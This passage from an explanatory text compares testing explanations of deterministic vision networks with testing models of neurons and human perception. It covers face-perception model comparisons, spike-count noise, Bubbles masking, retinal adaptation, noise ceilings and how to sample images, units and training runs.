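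These images would count differently in a test of an explanation, because a complete explanation of an ordinary network has to include its sensitivity to small patterns that mean little to people. When the same network serves as a model of IT, that sensitivity is an error if the neurons lack it. The result comes from a conference abstract that compares only two networks and gives no effect sizes, so it is better evidence that networks with equal scores can differ than that adversarial training generally makes networks more like IT.

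Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to human judgements in *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*. They asked 864 people to judge how different two faces looked, and compared six models with the same architecture but different training. Some learned from photographs and others from faces made by a 3D generator. Two models learned to identify faces, two to reconstruct images and one to classify objects. The sixth learned inverse rendering, which means recovering the generator's settings, such as face shape and lighting, from the image.

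Guo and colleagues synthesised face pairs to separate the models. They trained each model three times from different random starting weights, because two runs of the same training can give different networks. For each model, let s be how well a second run predicts the first, and r how well the best rival does. The search maximised the average of

−e^(−10(s − r))

This value is −0.05 when s is 0.8 and r is 0.5, and it falls to −2.7 if r rises to 0.9. The search therefore concentrates on models that a rival can still imitate. A difference helps only if it is larger than the difference between two runs.

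| Faces | Best models with random pairs | Best models with synthesised pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3D generator, facing forward | No significant differences | All except identification and reconstruction trained on generated faces |
| 3D generator, heads turned | Inverse rendering, identification trained on generated faces, reconstruction trained on photographs | Inverse rendering, reconstruction trained on photographs |
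| Photorealistic generator | Identification trained on photographs | Identification trained on photographs, object classification |

These results support the suspicion that the 2022 face experiment favoured its winning model, which had also learned inverse rendering. The inverse-rendering model did well on faces from its own generator, but did worse than the identification model trained on photographs when the faces came from the photorealistic generator. With all conditions combined, these two models and the object-classification model were statistically indistinguishable and beat the other three. Even these models were much less accurate than differences among the participants would allow.

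### Practical conditions

A network with fixed weights gives the same activation each time it receives the same image, provided random steps such as dropout are off, but a neuron's response varies. Suppose two images make a neuron fire on average 20 and 30 times a second, and the experimenter counts spikes for a tenth of a second. The average counts are 2 and 3. If the variance of each count equals its average, a common approximation, the difference between two single counts has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2, which is more than twice the real difference of 1. The experimenter must show each image 20 times and average the counts to reduce this standard deviation to 0.5.

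Repeating each image limits how many images an experiment can include. Gondur and colleagues showed each image for a tenth of a second, followed by an equally long blank. At that pace, showing 1.2 million photographs once would take 67 hours, and showing them 20 times would take over 1,300. Even large-scale recordings use far fewer images. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) uses recordings by Papale and co-workers of responses to 20,000 photographs, from 1,046 electrodes in one monkey and 960 in another. The electrodes also reach only a small sample of the neurons in each area, whereas an experimenter can read every unit in a network.

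Researchers can't compute gradients for a person, so finding out which parts of an image matter to people is slow. In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) used a method called Bubbles, which covers an image except for a few randomly placed spots and records whether people can still recognise the object. They made 50 masked versions of each of 40 images and collected about 18 responses to each version, or 36,000 in all. A network would need only one evaluation per masked version, or 2,000 in all, and gradients could provide another kind of map without any masks.

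Muzellec and colleagues propose a more efficient way to study people, using attribution maps from networks to choose which pixels to show. They then check whether people succeed and fail on the same images as they do when shown the full images. Accuracy alone is not enough to establish this. When people saw the object without its background, they were right 93 per cent of the time, but their pattern of successes across images correlated at only 0.38 with the pattern for full images. With Bubbles masks that left 80 per cent of the pixels visible, accuracy was lower, at 83 per cent, but the correlation was higher, at 0.56.

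Experimenters can also intervene much more precisely in a network, by setting a single weight to zero or replacing one activation. They can do the same in a digital twin, but the result describes the twin's mechanism, which may differ from the biological one. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) gives an example. Some cells in the retina respond when a flash is missing from a regular series. A deep network predicted this response, and its internal parts suggested that the retina produces it by combining several types of bipolar cell with different timing. But later work found that the key component was an inhibitory amacrine cell whose connections weaken with use.

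Neurons also adapt, so their responses depend on earlier images as well as the current one. According to Virgili and Marre, the filter that a linear-nonlinear model assigns to a retinal cell depends on the images used to measure it. If a filter measured on simple patterns fails on photographs, the explanation may have been too simple, or the cell may have adapted to the photographs. A network with fixed weights can't adapt like this, so the error must lie in the explanation or in how someone measured it. Gondur and colleagues reduced the effects of adaptation by showing a blank screen, then a brief image, and counting spikes soon afterwards. Adaptation can still affect tests of networks when people label the images, as it did when the labeller in the curve study began to see afterimages.

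People and animals also get tired. Each participant in the face study arranged six pairs of faces at a time and did this only 24 times, so the study needed many participants to cover all its images, and those participants differed from one another. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) also found differences between people when it adjusted models of brain scans to match each person's judgements of similarity. For some people, the adjusted models matched their judgements much better and predicted their brain activity almost as well as before, but for others the predictions got noticeably worse. Copies of a network are identical, though networks from separate training runs differ.

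### Statistics for a deterministic network

If an explanation predicts 0.2 for one image and the network's activation is 0.9, one measurement is enough to show the error. For a neuron, part of the difference may be noise. Averaging a neuron's responses over R presentations of the image leaves a noise variance of v/R, where v is the variance of a single response, so even a perfect explanation would have an average squared error of v/R. Neuroscientists therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach with such data. A test that compares an explanation only with a network's activations doesn't need repeated measurements or a noise ceiling.

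The choice of images still matters. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an explanation's predictions are too high or too low on average, and uses I randomly chosen images. If w is the variance of the true errors between images, the standard error of the average is

√((w + v/R) / I)

For a network, v is zero. The table uses w = 1, with v = 4 for the neuron.

| Images | Presentations of each | Standard error, neuron | Standard error, network |
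|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Showing a network the same 100 images four times gives no more information than showing them once. Even for a neuron, 400 different images give a better estimate of the explanation's average error than 100 images shown four times each. Repeats are still necessary to tell whether the explanation of a neuron fails on a particular image. The formula also assumes that the tester chose the images at random. A synthesised counterexample shows that an error exists, but not how common it is.

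Whether the tester must also sample units depends on the claim. "Unit 3b:379 detects curves" is about one unit, so the tester needs enough images but no other units. Testing the claim "Most units in this layer have a simple description" requires either a random sample of the layer's units or all of them. Choosing only units that look interpretable would bias the result, much as keeping only well-predicted neurons may bias a study of V4.

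A claim about the published InceptionV1 can be tested on that network alone, but a claim that a kind of training makes networks rely on texture, or resemble human vision, must be tested on several training runs. Testing one network on thousands of images can't show how much the result would vary between runs. Guo and colleagues trained each model three times but compared only one run of each with people, so their statistical tests don't account for variation between runs.

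Muzellec and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on 11 types of network and found that maps differed far more between methods than between training runs, so repeating one method on ten runs would miss most of the variation. Tests in which people label images or choose between photographs still need several people and an estimate of how much they disagree, because people's responses are noisy even if the network's are not.
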